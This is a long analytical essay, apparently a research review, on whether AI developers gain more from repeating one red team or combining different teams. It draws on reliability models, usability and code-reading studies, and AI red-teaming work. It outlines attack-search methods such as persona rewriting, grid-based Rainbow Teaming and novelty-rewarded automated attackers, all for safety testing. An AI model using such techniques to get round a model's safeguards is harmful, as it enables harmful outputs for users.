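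Littlewood and colleagues show that if two rounds by A would leave as much undetected as two rounds by B, then one round by each leaves less than either, unless the teams have identical miss probabilities. This follows because a square can't be negative. If *a* and *b* are the probabilities that A and B miss a given flaw, the average of (*a* − *b*)² is E[*a*²] + E[*b*²] − 2E[*ab*]. That average is zero only if *a* and *b* are the same for every flaw, and otherwise E[*ab*] is below the midpoint between E[*a*²] and E[*b*²].

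The same inequality is useful when a developer doesn't know which team is stronger. Running each team once would leave no more undetected, on average, than picking one team at random and running it twice.

A second team can do as well as the first in a single round and still add less than a second round by the first team would. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of failure. Team A misses 40% of the first kind and 60% of the second, while team B misses 10% of the first and 90% of the second. Each team finds half of all failures in one round, but two rounds by A leave 26% unfound, compared with 29% for one round by each team. The mixed pair does worse because both teams miss more of the second kind, and B misses more of it than A does. If two teams do equally well in a single round and their miss rates have a negative covariance across kinds of failure, one round by each is guaranteed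 to find more than two rounds by the same team.

Littlewood and colleagues extend the result to larger numbers of teams. If the developer has no reason to prefer one team to another, alone or in combination, it should spread the rounds as evenly as possible. For example, it should split five rounds among three teams as two, two and one instead of three, one and one. Real teams are rarely this evenly matched, but the paper suggests adjusting the size of a round, for example by giving the weaker team more hours, until the developer has no reason to prefer either. The extra hours cost money, so the developer should compare that arrangement with spending the same sum on the stronger team.

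### Weighting failures by their effect

The team that finds the most failures may not improve reliability the most, because some faults very rarely cause trouble. According to Littlewood and colleagues' 2001 review, a study of large IBM systems found that a third of the faults it uncovered each caused trouble only about once in 5,000 years.

The 2000 paper therefore has a second version of the model, which weights each fault by its share of the program's failures in use instead of by how likely the fault is to be present. The formulas keep the same form, but their averages, variances and covariances are computed with the new weights.

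The weights can change which plan is best. In the earlier example of ten content and security failures, if the security failures cause 90% of the incidents after release, one round by each team still leaves 18% of the incidents, because the pair misses both kinds equally often. Two rounds by the security team leave only 11.7%. A developer trying to prevent incidents should therefore repeat the security team, even though the mixed pair finds more failures on average (8.2 rather than 5.75).

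The paper's weights reflect how often a fault causes trouble, so a rare but disastrous fault gets little weight. The same algebra would work with weights for expected harm, but the developer would need a source for them other than its red teams' findings.

### Checkers and testers of railway signalling

Littlewood and colleagues illustrated the model with data from an earlier experiment on railway signalling software. Psychologists had trained 88 computer science students, half to check code by reading it and half to test programs by running them. Each student examined two simulated programs, each containing eight planted faults of kinds the researchers had found at signalling contractors. After exclusions, the data covered 27 checkers and 36 testers.

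The proportion of checkers who missed a fault estimates *a*(*i*), and the proportion of testers who missed it estimates *b*(*i*). Some faults were much easier for one group to find. For example, 78% of the checkers missed one fault in the first program, compared with 19% of the testers. In the second program, 15% of the checkers missed a fault that 94% of the testers missed.

| Average share of faults missed | Program 1 | Program 2 | Both programs |
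|---|---|---|---|
| One checker | 41.2% | 44.0% | 42.6% |
| One tester | 47.2% | 49.3% | 48.3% |
| Two checkers | 23.5% | 25.3% | 24.4% |
| Two testers | 28.2% | 32.9% | 30.6% |
| A checker and a tester | 19.9% | 17.9% | 18.9% |
| The same pair, under statistical independence | 19.4% | 21.7% | 20.6% |

The pair of one checker and one tester did best on both programs, although testers were weaker than checkers. On the first program, it did so despite a slightly positive covariance, so opposite strengths aren't necessary either. The tester only has to be less similar to the first checker than a second checker would be.

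The students didn't work in pairs, however. The figures for pairs come from multiplying individual miss rates, so they rely on the model's assumption that the members of a pair don't influence each other. They show that useful diversity can occur, but give little idea of how large it would be between professional red teams, because the participants were students and there were only 16 planted faults.

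A developer is more likely to have data on broad kinds of failure than on individual failures. The 2000 paper also tries this broader grouping, separating faults in labels for train routes from all other faults. Checkers missed 70% of the label faults and 33% of the rest, while testers missed 29% and 55%. For a new program with equal numbers of both kinds, the paper calculates that two testers would leave slightly fewer faults (19.2%) than a checker and a tester (19.4%).

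That win probably isn't real. The calculation treats all faults of one kind as equally hard, and the paper warns that this makes repetition look better than it is. Including the variation in difficulty within each kind, using the same data, raises the figure for two testers to about 23% and leaves the mixed pair at about 19%. A developer that plans with categories as broad as "content" and "security" will likewise tend to overrate a second round by the same team.

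### How far the model fits AI models

The model assumes that a system has separate, countable faults. In an ordinary program, a programmer can define a fault as the set of inputs that start working after a particular repair. An AI model's failures have less clear boundaries. When Microsoft's red team found that a model obeyed harmful instructions inside images, it could have counted this as one failure or as one for each forbidden subject.

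How developers count failures can determine which team should go next. If the content team in the earlier example split each of its five failures into ten, the list would contain 50 content failures and five security failures, though the model would be the same. Two rounds by the content team would then find 89% of the list, while one round by each team would still find 82%. Developers should settle how to group failures before they compare teams. The randomness of a model's replies is less of a problem, because a failure that appears once in twenty tries just has a higher miss probability.

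Only the weighted version assumes that a fault disappears once someone has found it. The 2001 review is sceptical of this assumption even for ordinary software, warning that there is no limit to the damage a bad repair can do and that the cautious course is to treat a repaired program as a new one. The warning applies at least as strongly to an AI model, since retraining can change its behaviour well beyond the failure that prompted it. A developer that retrains between rounds is no longer testing for the same set of failures. Checking whether the repair worked may also be a good reason to bring back the first team, though the mathematics leaves it out.

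The probability model assumes stable miss probabilities, so a second round is a fresh attempt with the same strengths and weaknesses. In the railway data, the "second round" was another student with the same training. A human red team remembers what it tried and can look elsewhere, which should make its second round better than the probability model predicts. Its methods may also change. The auditors in Taylor and colleagues' experiment caught a different guilty model once they were allowed to train the models they were auditing, so in the probability model's terms they had become a different team. Automated attackers that start each run without memory fit the assumption much better.

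Training the AI model on A's attacks has the opposite effect. In the probability model, it makes A more likely to miss flaws in the next round, which strengthens the case for a team that attacks differently.

Finally, the model assumes that the teams don't influence each other. In *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures*, Salako and Strigini (2013) drop the equivalent assumption for teams that write separate versions of a program. If we apply their result to red-teaming, the chance that both teams miss a failure gains a third term, the average covariance from influences common to both.

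Suppose a launch date may be moved up after the teams have started. Each team misses a certain failure with probability 0.8 if the date moves and 0.2 if it doesn't. If the two cases are equally likely, each team misses the failure half the time. If the teams' misses were independent, the chance that both miss it would be 25%, but it is actually 34%, the average of 0.8² and 0.2². The shared deadline accounts for all nine additional percentage points, even if the teams never communicate.

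Salako and Strigini point out, however, that blind spots from a shared education don't violate the original assumption, because they already appear as high miss probabilities for the same failures. Separating the teams helps only with influences that vary from project to project and push both teams in the same direction, and only if the separation doesn't make either team worse at its job.

An influence common to two teams can be worth keeping. Salako and Strigini show that it can lower the chance of both teams missing the same thing if it helps one team where it hinders the other. A manager could produce this effect by watching which attacks team A favours and steering team B towards others, or by giving B the list of what A has found. They also show that, even with common influences, giving two teams different methods does at least as well as giving them the same one, provided that two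 teams sharing a method would do equally well with either. This holds on average, so a particular pair of teams can still miss the same things.

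## How much do independent teams' findings overlap where this has been measured?

The best measurements come from usability testing, in which specialists look for the places where a website or program confuses its users. Rolf Molich has led a series of studies called Comparative Usability Evaluation (CUE), in which many teams separately examine the same product. In CUE-2, nine organisations tested Hotmail, Microsoft's email website. They reported 310 different problems, of which 232 (75%) were each reported by only one organisation. Only two problems were reported by six or more. The organisations could choose which tasks to give their test users, but that explains little of the difference, because about 70% of the findings were unique even on tasks that most or all of the organisations used.

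For CUE-4, Molich and Robin Jeffries had 17 experienced teams evaluate the booking website of the Hotel Pennsylvania in New York. The teams reported 340 problems. Only nine were reported by more than half the teams, and 205 (60%) were each reported by only one team, including 61 classed as serious or critical.

### Low overlap between teams with the same goal

All the teams in each study had the same task, so teams can produce very different lists without having different goals. Even equally skilled teams should have low overlap when each finds only a small part of what is there. Suppose a product has 100 problems that are equally hard to find, and two equally good teams each find 20 of them at random. On average, they will have four problems in common, which leaves 36 distinct problems, 32 of them (89%) on one list only.

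If a developer's content team and security team share few findings, the developer can't assume that their different objectives are the reason. The developer first needs to know how much findings overlap between teams with the same objective and similar skill, access and time. If two such content teams share 15% of their combined findings, and a content team and a security team share 12%, the different objectives explain at most three percentage points of the difference between the lists.

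CUE-4 allows a comparison between methods, though not between goals. Nine teams watched people use the site (usability tests), and eight had specialists examine it themselves (expert reviews). In *Heuristic Evaluation of User Interfaces versus Usability Testing*, Lauesen and Musgrove (2005) matched the roughly 600 individual reports afresh and identified 145 distinct problems. The reviewers missed 39 of the 111 problems that the tests found (35%) and reported another 34 that no test found.

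To test whether these figures show that the two methods find different things, Lauesen and Musgrove calculated how the reports would be spread if the method made no difference. For a problem that five teams reported, they assumed that any five of the 17 teams were equally likely to have reported it, and calculated how often each mixture of testing and reviewing teams would occur. They did the same for problems with other numbers of reports.

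| Problems reported by | Expected by chance | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Testing teams only | 37 | 39 |
| Reviewing teams only | 31 | 34 |
| Both kinds of team | 77 | 72 |

Even if the 17 teams had been split at random into groups of nine and eight, each group would, on average, have found more than 30 problems that the other missed. Lauesen and Musgrove conclude that the two kinds of team were equally likely to find a given problem. That is slightly too strong, because the testing teams found five problems unusually often, when about two would be expected by chance. But the difference is small, and the original analysis of CUE-4 also found no practical difference between the methods.

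This result applies to a finished website that reviewers could use. Lauesen and Musgrove say reviewers do much worse early in development, when there is only a mock-up and a developer has to explain the screens, and find about half the problems that real users run into. The methods may have given such similar results in CUE-4 because both groups could see and do much the same things. Red teams with different access to a model could well differ more in their findings.

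### Readers with assigned perspectives

The closest controlled evidence on the effect of different goals comes from research on reading software requirements documents, which describe what a program should do before anyone writes it. In perspective-based reading, each reviewer takes the role of someone who will use the document. The tester drafts tests for every requirement, the designer sketches a design, and the user writes a manual. Each also answers set questions while working. The tester, for example, checks whether another requirement would call for a similar test with a contradictory result.

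*The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading* (Basili, Green and colleagues, 1996) tested this on professional developers at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. Twelve were in a pilot in 1994 and another 14 in the main run in 1995. On the first day they looked for defects in their usual way, guided by a list of concerns NASA had built up over time. On the second day the researchers taught each of them one perspective and gave them different documents. Two of the documents described everyday systems, a cash machine and a parking garage, and two came from NASA's own work on flight dynamics. The researchers had planted between 15 and 29 defects in each.

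The developers worked alone, so Basili and colleagues estimated what a team would have found by combining individual lists. They compared the combined lists of three readers, one from each perspective, with those of three people who had read in the usual way, and averaged over all possible teams.

| Share of planted defects found | One reader, usual way | One reader, with a perspective | Three readers, usual way | Three readers, one per perspective |
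|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994, everyday systems | 20.6% | 24.9% | 44.3% | 52.9% |
| 1994, NASA documents | 13.6% | 13.4% | 30.1% | 31.3% |
| 1995, everyday systems | 24.6% | 32.1% | 48.2% | 62.4% |
| 1995, NASA documents | 47.2% | 51.2% | 79.3% | 85.3% |

The teams with perspectives did better in all four comparisons, and both differences in 1995 were statistically significant. The researchers tested significance by swapping readers between the two groups in every possible way and recalculating the teams' advantage each time. For the everyday systems in 1995, the actual grouping gave the second-largest advantage of the 3,003 groupings.

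It is less clear that the teams gained from having different goals. For the everyday systems in 1995, individual readers also did significantly better with a perspective, which Basili and colleagues hadn't expected. That alone would improve a team's results, even if its members all looked for the same things. If readers miss defects independently, three who each find 24.6% of them, the rate without a perspective, would together find about 57%. Three who each find 32.1%, the rate with one, would find about 69%. By this rough calculation, better individual reading accounts for nearly 12 of the 14 points that the teams gained, and reduced overlap would account for the rest.

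The readers may also have improved for reasons unrelated to their perspectives. Everyone used the new technique on the second day, after a day's practice, and no control group kept using the old one. The new technique gave readers a procedure and something to produce, so it changed how they worked as well as what they looked for.

Some readers barely took up their assigned goal. Less experienced readers seemed to follow the technique more closely, while more experienced ones tended to fall back on their habits. One commented, "I reverted to what I normally do." Readers were especially tempted to do this with the familiar NASA documents, where the three perspectives also overlapped more. A red team of veteran jailbreakers might also fall back on their habits when given a new brief, and a developer would find out only by looking at the attacks they tried.

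### Are the perspectives really different?

To isolate the effect of different goals, a study has to compare three readers who have different perspectives with three who share one. *Are the Perspectives Really Different?* (Regnell, Runeson and Thelin, 2000) came close to this with 30 master's students at Lund University, ten for each perspective, who each read either the cash-machine or the parking-garage document. The three groups didn't differ significantly in how many defects they found, how many they found per hour, or which ones they found. Of the 24 defects that anyone found in the parking-garage document, 10 were each found by at least one reader from every group. A defect that many of the students reading as users noticed was usually one that many of those reading as designers and testers noticed too.

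Regnell and colleagues didn't put their readers into teams, but they published every reader's findings, so it is possible to work out what each combination of three would have found on average:

| Three readers | Parking garage | Cash machine |
|---|---|---|
| Three users | 50.7% | 50.9% |
| Three designers | 46.7% | 57.2% |
| Three testers | 45.3% | 47.2% |
| Average of these three teams | 47.6% | 51.8% |
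| One user, one designer and one tester | 47.7% | 53.1% |

(The cash-machine figures leave out one user, whose list of defects is blank in the published data.)

Mixed teams hardly improved on the average for teams with a shared perspective, gaining a tenth of a point on one document and a little over one point on the other. The NASA study lacked this same-goal baseline. On each document, repeating the best perspective would have beaten the mixture, although nobody could have known beforehand which perspective that would be. With only five readers per perspective for each document, the differences between rows could easily be due to chance.

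The study could have missed modest differences. Regnell and colleagues simulated experiments in which each perspective was better at finding its own third of the defects, and their test reliably detected advantages of more than 30 percentage points. They describe such differences as relatively small, but the average student found only 25% of the defects, so a 30-point advantage would be very large. A perspective that raised a reader's chance of finding certain defects from 20% to 30% might still be useful, but this study would probably not have detected the difference.

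### The other replications

Regnell and colleagues also summarise nine earlier experiments on guided reading. In one at Kaiserslautern, with 51 students, teams with perspectives again found more defects than teams that read without guidance. But the perspectives didn't differ significantly in how well they detected five classes of defect, which fits the idea that following a procedure helped more than the variety of perspectives. At Maryland in 1998, 66 students found a larger share of the defects with a perspective than without one, but found fewer defects per hour.

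Five of the nine experiments tested a related technique in which reviewers look for a particular class of defect, such as inconsistent data types or missing functions. This is closer to how developers divide red teams by type of harm. In the first experiment, at Maryland in 1995, reviewers using the technique found significantly more defects of their assigned class than reviewers without such instructions, and about as many other defects. A later experiment with eighteen professionals at Lucent Technologies had the same results. If that pattern held for red teams, a team with a narrow objective would find more problems in its own area without finding fewer elsewhere.

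Results were weaker in three European replications, where students in Bari and Linköping showed no significant advantage and students at Strathclyde showed an advantage on only one of two documents. A meta-analysis of the five experiments found that their results varied too much to treat as measurements of one effect. As possible explanations, it suggested that the American participants knew the notation better and that cruise control, the subject of one document, was more common in American cars. The available data were not sufficient to test these explanations, but they seem plausible because a reader who struggles to understand a document has little attention left for a special goal.

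A later meta-analysis by Ciolkowski found no clear benefit from perspective-based reading. On requirements documents, teams using it did better than those reading without guidance but worse than those using checklists. Since everyone on a team can use the same checklist, this too suggests that much of the early advantage came from having some structure. Ciolkowski also found strong indications of researcher bias, which is a reason to discount the more favourable results.

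These experiments moderately support giving red-teamers a specific task, but only weakly support the idea that giving them different tasks makes their findings complementary. Support for that idea is weakest when the teams differ only in whose point of view they take.

### Matching errors and false alarms

Measured overlap depends on which reports the analyst counts as the same problem. The original analysis of CUE-4 counted 340 problems, 60% of them reported only once. Lauesen and Musgrove counted 145 problems in the same teams' reports, with only 54 (37%) reported once. Teams described the same difficulty in different words, and some suggested a change instead of describing a problem. Musgrove, who matched the reports, also merged similar faults on different screens. When one team reported black text on dark green on one page and another team found similar text elsewhere, she counted one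 problem, because a careful developer who heard of either would fix both.

Neither count is simply wrong, but the choice between them greatly changes how much the teams appear to disagree. Even with Musgrove's more generous matching, more than a third of the problems were each reported by only one team. Teams will also seem to differ more than they do if they leave problems out of their reports. The organisers of CUE-4 limited each team to 50 problems, and seven teams reported 49 or 50, so some of these probably noticed more than they reported.

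The other objection is that many unique reports may be false alarms. Two teams will rarely raise the same false alarm by accident, so false alarms lower the measured overlap. Suppose two red teams each find 20 real failures, 10 of which are found by both. That gives 30 distinct failures and an overlap of 33%. If each team also reports 10 different false alarms, the combined list grows to 50 and the overlap falls to 20%, even though the teams have found the same real failures as before.

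In Lauesen and Musgrove's data, 24 of the 54 problems that only one team reported came from usability tests. These problems were real in the sense that at least one person had run into each of them. That person may be unusual, though, and a developer may reasonably decide not to redesign a page for them.

A problem that only one team reported as serious may still be minor. Of these problems, 20 came from reviewers and 11 from testing teams, a more uneven split than chance would usually produce. Lauesen and Musgrove suspect that reviewers rated such problems more severely because experts find it hard to tell how much trouble a problem will cause ordinary users.

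Planted defects avoid both objections, because the researchers know which defects are real and can tell when two readers have found the same one. The 15 readers of the parking-garage document at Lund found 24 defects between them, and only 3 of those (13%) had a single finder, compared with 37% for the 17 teams in CUE-4 even after Musgrove's matching. This suggests that matching errors and false alarms do inflate the number of unique findings in open-ended work. But planted defects may also be easier to notice than the oddities of a real website, so the gap doesn't measure the inflation. Regnell and colleagues also concede that a few reports they rejected as false may have described real defects that weren't on their list.

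### From websites to AI models

Even teams that test an AI model in exactly the same way will report different failures, because the model may refuse a request once and comply with the identical request later. A website or a document stays much the same from one team to the next. Suppose a prompt produces a harmful reply one time in ten, and two teams each send it five times. Each team has a 41% chance of seeing the failure. The chance that at least one team sees it is 65%, but the chance that both do is only 17%. If the model had many failures of this kind and both teams sent the same prompts, about a quarter of the failures found would be on both lists.

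The auditing agent in Sheshadri and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, gives an idea of how large this effect can be. Using only ordinary chat, it detected excessive deference in 17 of 64 runs. If the chance of success was the same in every run, two runs would both succeed only 7% of the time, and both would succeed in 15% of the pairs where at least one did. The agent, its instructions and its tools were the same throughout, so this is a same-goal baseline for an AI auditor. The baseline is rough because the runs covered several models, which may not have been equally hard to audit.

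A developer can remove some of this noise before comparing its teams by rerunning every attack they tried, including those that failed, perhaps 50 times each, and recording how often each one works. In the example above, both teams would then almost certainly see the failure. The repeats also help catch false alarms, since a failure that never recurs may have been a rater's mistake. They don't correct for attacks that a team happened not to think of, so the developer still needs to compare teams that share an objective.

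The shuffling test that Basili and colleagues used suits this because it makes few assumptions about how failures are distributed. The developer would swap teams between objectives on paper and check whether the real arrangement covers more than the rearranged ones. The test can't show much with few teams. Four teams can form two pairs in only three ways, so the real pairing would have the highest coverage by chance one time in three. Automated red-teaming can provide dozens of runs for each objective, but the results may not hold for human teams.

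The reading experiments also leave out the largest differences between red teams. Users, designers and testers all read the same pages, and the researchers scored them against the same list of defects. The results therefore apply best to teams that share a definition of failure and attack the same part of a system, as several groups testing Gemma against one set of content policies may have done. They are weak evidence about a security team that scans the servers behind a chatbot while a content team types prompts into it. Those teams' lists will differ, because they can hardly find the same things.

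## Can varied instructions or automated search replace several teams?

The reading experiments suggest that teams that share a definition of failure gain little from different viewpoints. A developer with several such teams might do as well by keeping one and widening its search. The developer could give its red-teamers varied instructions, recruit or simulate people with different backgrounds, or use a program that looks for attacks that are both new and successful.

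### Assigned instructions

People who are free to attack as they like tend to return to subjects they know and tricks that work. At Google DeepMind, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024), in *STAR*, tried to prevent this by having a program write separate instructions for every conversation. The program filled in a template with up to five settings, most of them chosen at random:

- the rule in a content policy that the model should break
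- how hard the red-teamer should push (low, medium or high)
- the kind of use to imitate, such as looking up facts or entertainment
- a topic, which the red-teamer picked before starting
- for hate speech and stereotypes, a race, a gender or a combination of the two

One red-teamer might be told to elicit a stereotype about Asian women from the model while pretending to look for entertainment and applying little pressure. In January 2024, 225 people following instructions like these held 8,360 conversations, averaging about 16 turns each. They were paid by the hour, so they had less reason to reuse a template than Ganguli and colleagues' crowdworkers.

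To see which topics the attacks covered, Weidinger and colleagues compared their conversations with Anthropic's 2022 crowdworker data, conversations from a public red-teaming contest at DEF CON in 2023, and conversations that real users had flagged for a model's undesirable behaviour. Software sorted up to 4,000 conversations from each source into 20 groups by similarity of meaning. The shares below come from adding up the published counts.

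| Source | Three largest groups | Share of conversations in those three |
|---|---|---|
| STAR | Gender and race bias; racism; medicine and wellness | 56% |
| Anthropic, 2022 | Help with malicious acts; creative and sexual writing; crime | 52% |
| DEF CON, 2023 | Refusals and AI training; personal and financial data; passwords | 43% |
| Users' complaints | Advice; images and software; refusals | 55% |

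The instructions clearly steered people, since bias and medicine were among the subjects they specified. But by this count, STAR's attacks were slightly more concentrated than those of the other two red-teaming efforts. Weidinger and colleagues mainly claim that structured instructions give a developer more control over where people search, without causing more clustering than open-ended ones. The comparison is loose because each effort used different people and models, and a model's writing style can affect the grouping.

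The users' complaints are the more worrying result. About 44% of them fell into the groups on advice and on images and software, compared with about 1% of the conversations in each red-teaming set. Many of these complaints may be about ordinary mistakes that no safety policy forbids, and STAR's red-teamers couldn't upload files. But if some of them matter for safety, a program that bases its instructions on the existing policy won't direct anyone to look for those problems.

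Random assignment also lets the developer analyse the results like an experiment. The model was not significantly more likely to produce hate speech or stereotypes about any one race or gender, but it was more likely to reproduce stereotypes about women of colour than about white men. Red-teamers who chose their own targets might not have attacked each combination of race and gender often enough to reveal this. The equal-treatment team in the earlier airline example would look for the same kind of pattern, so in this case assigning instructions replaced part of a second team's work.

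There is a limit to how much a developer can vary the instructions. Weidinger and colleagues stopped at five settings because people can only keep so many in mind. They also warn that such detailed instructions may make it harder for specialists to use their expertise, and suggest giving specialists the settings as a source of ideas instead.

### Attackers and raters from the groups concerned

STAR also tested whether people are better at attacking a model when the attack targets their own group. Members of the targeted group carried out half of these attacks, and outsiders the other half. Members got the model to break the assigned rule in 26% of conversations and outsiders in 29%, which is not a significant difference.

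The raters' backgrounds mattered more. Members of the targeted group judged that the model had broken the rule in 45% of conversations, compared with about 39% for outsiders. (One passage in the paper gives 30% for outsiders, but the tables give 38% or 39%.) The difference was significant for hate speech but not for stereotypes. Members more often objected to indirect references and flattering stereotypes, while outsiders seemed more willing to accept a reply that contained a disclaimer. Changing the raters therefore changed which replies counted as failures, even though everyone applied the same rule.

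Weidinger and colleagues also recorded why raters disagreed. Two people rated each conversation on a four-point scale and explained their ratings in writing. If their ratings differed by two or more points, a third person read both explanations and gave another rating. Many disputes were about the policy, such as whether a story that contains a stereotype promotes it, or whether the model is to blame if the red-teamer tricked it. A developer can use these disputes to clarify its rules. The procedure is time-consuming, though, as rating took slightly more hours than attacking, and agreement was still only moderate (alpha = 0.50).

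An attacker's background may matter more for harms that outsiders wouldn't think of. For *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul. Many people regard this group as inferior to graduates of the capital's prestigious universities, a prejudice that can easily pass for a fair judgement of merit. The participants used their experience of discrimination to work out how to expose this prejudice in language models.

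All 20 participants belonged to the stigmatised group, so the study doesn't show that outsiders would have found less. But STAR's list of races and genders could not have produced an instruction to test for this prejudice. People with different backgrounds can add to the list of harms as well as find new ways to provoke the ones already on it. Kim and colleagues also report that taking part had downsides for the participants, including stress and negative thoughts about their own group, although it gave them a greater sense of agency.

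### Simulated people

A developer could avoid these costs by simulating the people. In *Persona Teaming*, Deng, Kim and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite harmful requests as a particular persona would write them. They wrote four personas by hand, two experts in manipulation and two ordinary users, and had a model generate others to suit each request. In most conditions they added the personas to RainbowPlus, an existing automated attacker that varies the type of risk and the style of attack. The baseline was RainbowPlus without personas. GPT-4o wrote the attacks, answered them and rated its own answers.

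In the follow-up paper *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as attacker and rater but tried the attacks on six models from three developers. The diversity score in the table runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the prompts share fewer words.

| Personas added to RainbowPlus | Success, GPT-4o (2025) | Diversity (2025) | Average success, six models (2026) | Diversity (2026) |
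|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 0.61 | 15% | 0.59 |
| Political strategist | 18% | 0.49 | 21% | 0.55 |
| Historical revisionist | 28% | 0.51 | 26% | 0.58 |
| Stay-at-home mother | 13% | 0.60 | 14% | 0.57 |
| Yoga instructor | 13% | 0.54 | 13% | 0.63 |
| Generated experts | 23% | 0.62 | 22% | 0.63 |
| Generated ordinary users | 15% | 0.67 | 16% | 0.67 |

The advantage shrank when the researchers tested more models. The best persona improved on the baseline by 144% with GPT-4o alone, but by only 68% across the six models. The two hand-written personas of ordinary users did slightly worse than no persona. The historical revisionist persona succeeded largely by setting requests in the past, which was already one of the baseline's attack styles, so much of its gain may come from using one effective style more often. The generated expert personas are more promising because they raised both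 success and diversity in both studies.

The 2026 paper suggests that a persona's goals and motives make attacks succeed, while details such as age, job and family make them more varied. But the diversity score measures wording, and two prompts that share almost no words can exploit the same weakness. The main reason to have a second team is to uncover more distinct failures, and the score doesn't show whether personas do that.

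Deng and colleagues also gave a version of the tool to 11 people who test generative AI professionally. All were surprised by some of the prompts it generated from personas they had written. One thought most of the prompts sounded like outsiders describing a group rather than members of it. Some held back when the persona was themselves and went further with an invented character, so the same person may attack differently under another persona. The participants broadly agreed that the tool shouldn't replace human red-teamers. Those who edited the generated prompts more had more successes (the correlation was 0.79), whereas those who wrote more personas had fewer. Because there were so few participants, and all of them tried the tool after two other methods, this is at most a hint that varied prompts need persistent follow-up.

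### Search that rewards novelty

Automated attackers, like people, tend to repeat what works. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had a language model write half a million questions for a DeepMind chatbot, and a classifier judged 3.7% of the replies offensive. They then trained the question-writing model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for offensive replies and penalising it for straying too far from its earlier writing. With the weakest penalty they tried, more than 40% of its questions succeeded, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", because the model had settled on asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible.

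A method called Rainbow Teaming, which RainbowPlus builds on, avoids this by making attacks compete only with others of the same kind. In its basic form, the search works as follows:

1. The developer draws up a grid with types of risk, such as fraud or discrimination, along one side and styles of attack, such as misspelling or role-play, along the other.
2. The program picks an attack it already has and a cell in the grid, and a language model rewrites the attack to fit that cell.
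3. The program sends the new attack to the model under test, and a model rater assesses the reply.
4. If the new attack works better than the one already in the cell, it takes its place. Otherwise the program discards it.

The program repeats the last three steps many times. For example, it might have nine strong attacks that all use role-play to produce hate speech, and one weak attack that uses misspelling to get help with fraud. A search that kept only the nine most successful attacks would drop the one on fraud. The grid keeps it because no other attack occupies that cell, and the program may later improve it or adapt it to another style. A cell that stays weak is also informative, though the developer can't tell whether the model resists such attacks or the attacker is poor at that style.

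The developer can also reward novelty directly. OpenAI reported in 2024 that automated attackers often either repeat known strategies or produce new ones that don't work. It therefore had one model suggest attack goals and trained another to achieve them, rewarding the second model both for succeeding and for differing from its own past attacks.

*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured what two rules contribute to an automated search for failures. The program searched for six kinds of failure in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. One rule required it to vary its prompts, and the other required it to cover the six kinds of failure.

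| Search | Failures found | Categories covered |
|---|---|---|
| Both rules | 47 | 6 of 6 |
| Without the variety rule | 39 | 4 of 6 |
| Without the coverage rule | 44 | 2 of 6 |

Dropping the coverage rule reduced the total by only three failures, but left four of the six categories with none. A developer that looked only at the total would hardly have noticed. The rule works because someone had listed the six categories beforehand, so it does not ensure coverage of any category missing from that list.

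### People and programs compared

Wei and colleagues also had three human experts attack the same model, with the same number of queries and the same scoring rubric. The experts found 12 failures and the program found 47, but the experts' failures covered five categories, more than the program covered without its coverage rule. The counts don't show whether the program also found the experts' 12, and the value of keeping the experts depends on that. Some of the failures are also debatable. One case that the paper classes as data exfiltration consisted of personal details the model had made up.

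A much larger comparison also favours automation. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 security challenges run by the researchers' company, Dreadnode. Users who automated at least part of their attack solved a challenge 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked by hand. Full automation did better (76.9%) than a mixture of automated and manual work (63.1%).

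The users chose their own methods, and those who can write an attack program are probably already more skilled. Automated sessions also involved far more attempts, averaging 472.5 compared with 8 for manual ones. People who succeeded by hand were usually faster, with a median time of 1.5 minutes against 11.6, but Mulla and colleagues point out that few users would bother to automate a challenge they could solve in minutes.

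Most comparisons of human and automated attackers have such problems. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) notes that human attackers range from experts to beginners, and that an attempt takes far more effort for a person than for a program, so comparing success rates per attempt can unfairly favor either one. Automated attackers have also improved since these studies. Those that OpenAI used on GPT-6 Astra are probably much stronger than the ones the studies tested, so it is risky to rely on old results for the tasks where people did better.

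The Dreadnode challenges also had fixed goals, such as extracting a hidden piece of text, and the platform could automatically check whether a user had succeeded. The results therefore show who reaches a known target more often, but they are weak evidence of who is more likely to notice a failure that nobody has defined yet, which is the ability an extra human team might add.

Some older evidence suggests that people and programs search for failures in different places. Perez and colleagues compared their automated attackers with paid people who wrote questions to provoke a chatbot. The people's questions were themselves offensive 36% of the time, compared with at most 19% for the automated attackers. Perez and colleagues took this as a sign that the two approaches focus on different failures and complement each other. That is plausible, but the figures only measure how offensive the questions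 were, and different questions can still expose the same failure.

### What stays the same when the inputs vary

All these methods vary what goes into the model, but most keep the same list of harms and the same test for success. STAR took its rules from a single content policy. Both persona studies used the same model rater for every persona, and Wei and colleagues applied one rubric throughout. Separate teams can also differ in which harms they look for and how they judge success.

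A program testing the airline's chatbot could write complaints in the style of 500 customers, and its grid could include a row for discrimination. But if its rater judges each reply separately, the rater will always approve the polite request for receipts, so the program's miss probability for that failure is 1 however varied its prompts are.

Suppose the chatbot has ten failures that a single reply can reveal and five cases of unequal treatment that show up only when replies are compared. The numbers in this example are invented.

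| Arrangement | Average number found, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| A content team that finds 60% of the first kind | 6 |
| The same team with a wider search, finding 90% | 9 |
| The original content team and an equal-treatment team that finds 80% of the second kind | 10 |
| The wider search and the equal-treatment team | 13 |

Widening the search is well worth it here and may cost less than a second team. But the content team can find at most one more failure by widening its search further, and all five cases of unequal treatment would remain unfound.

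A developer can also change the success criterion of an automated search. In 2022, Perez and colleagues searched a chatbot's output for offensive replies, leaked training data, and real phone numbers that it presented as its own. They also compared how offensively it talked about different groups on average, which could catch a pattern that no single reply reveals. A developer that runs one program with four criteria in effect has four automated red teams, and this may be the cheapest way to get them for harms that it can define precisely.

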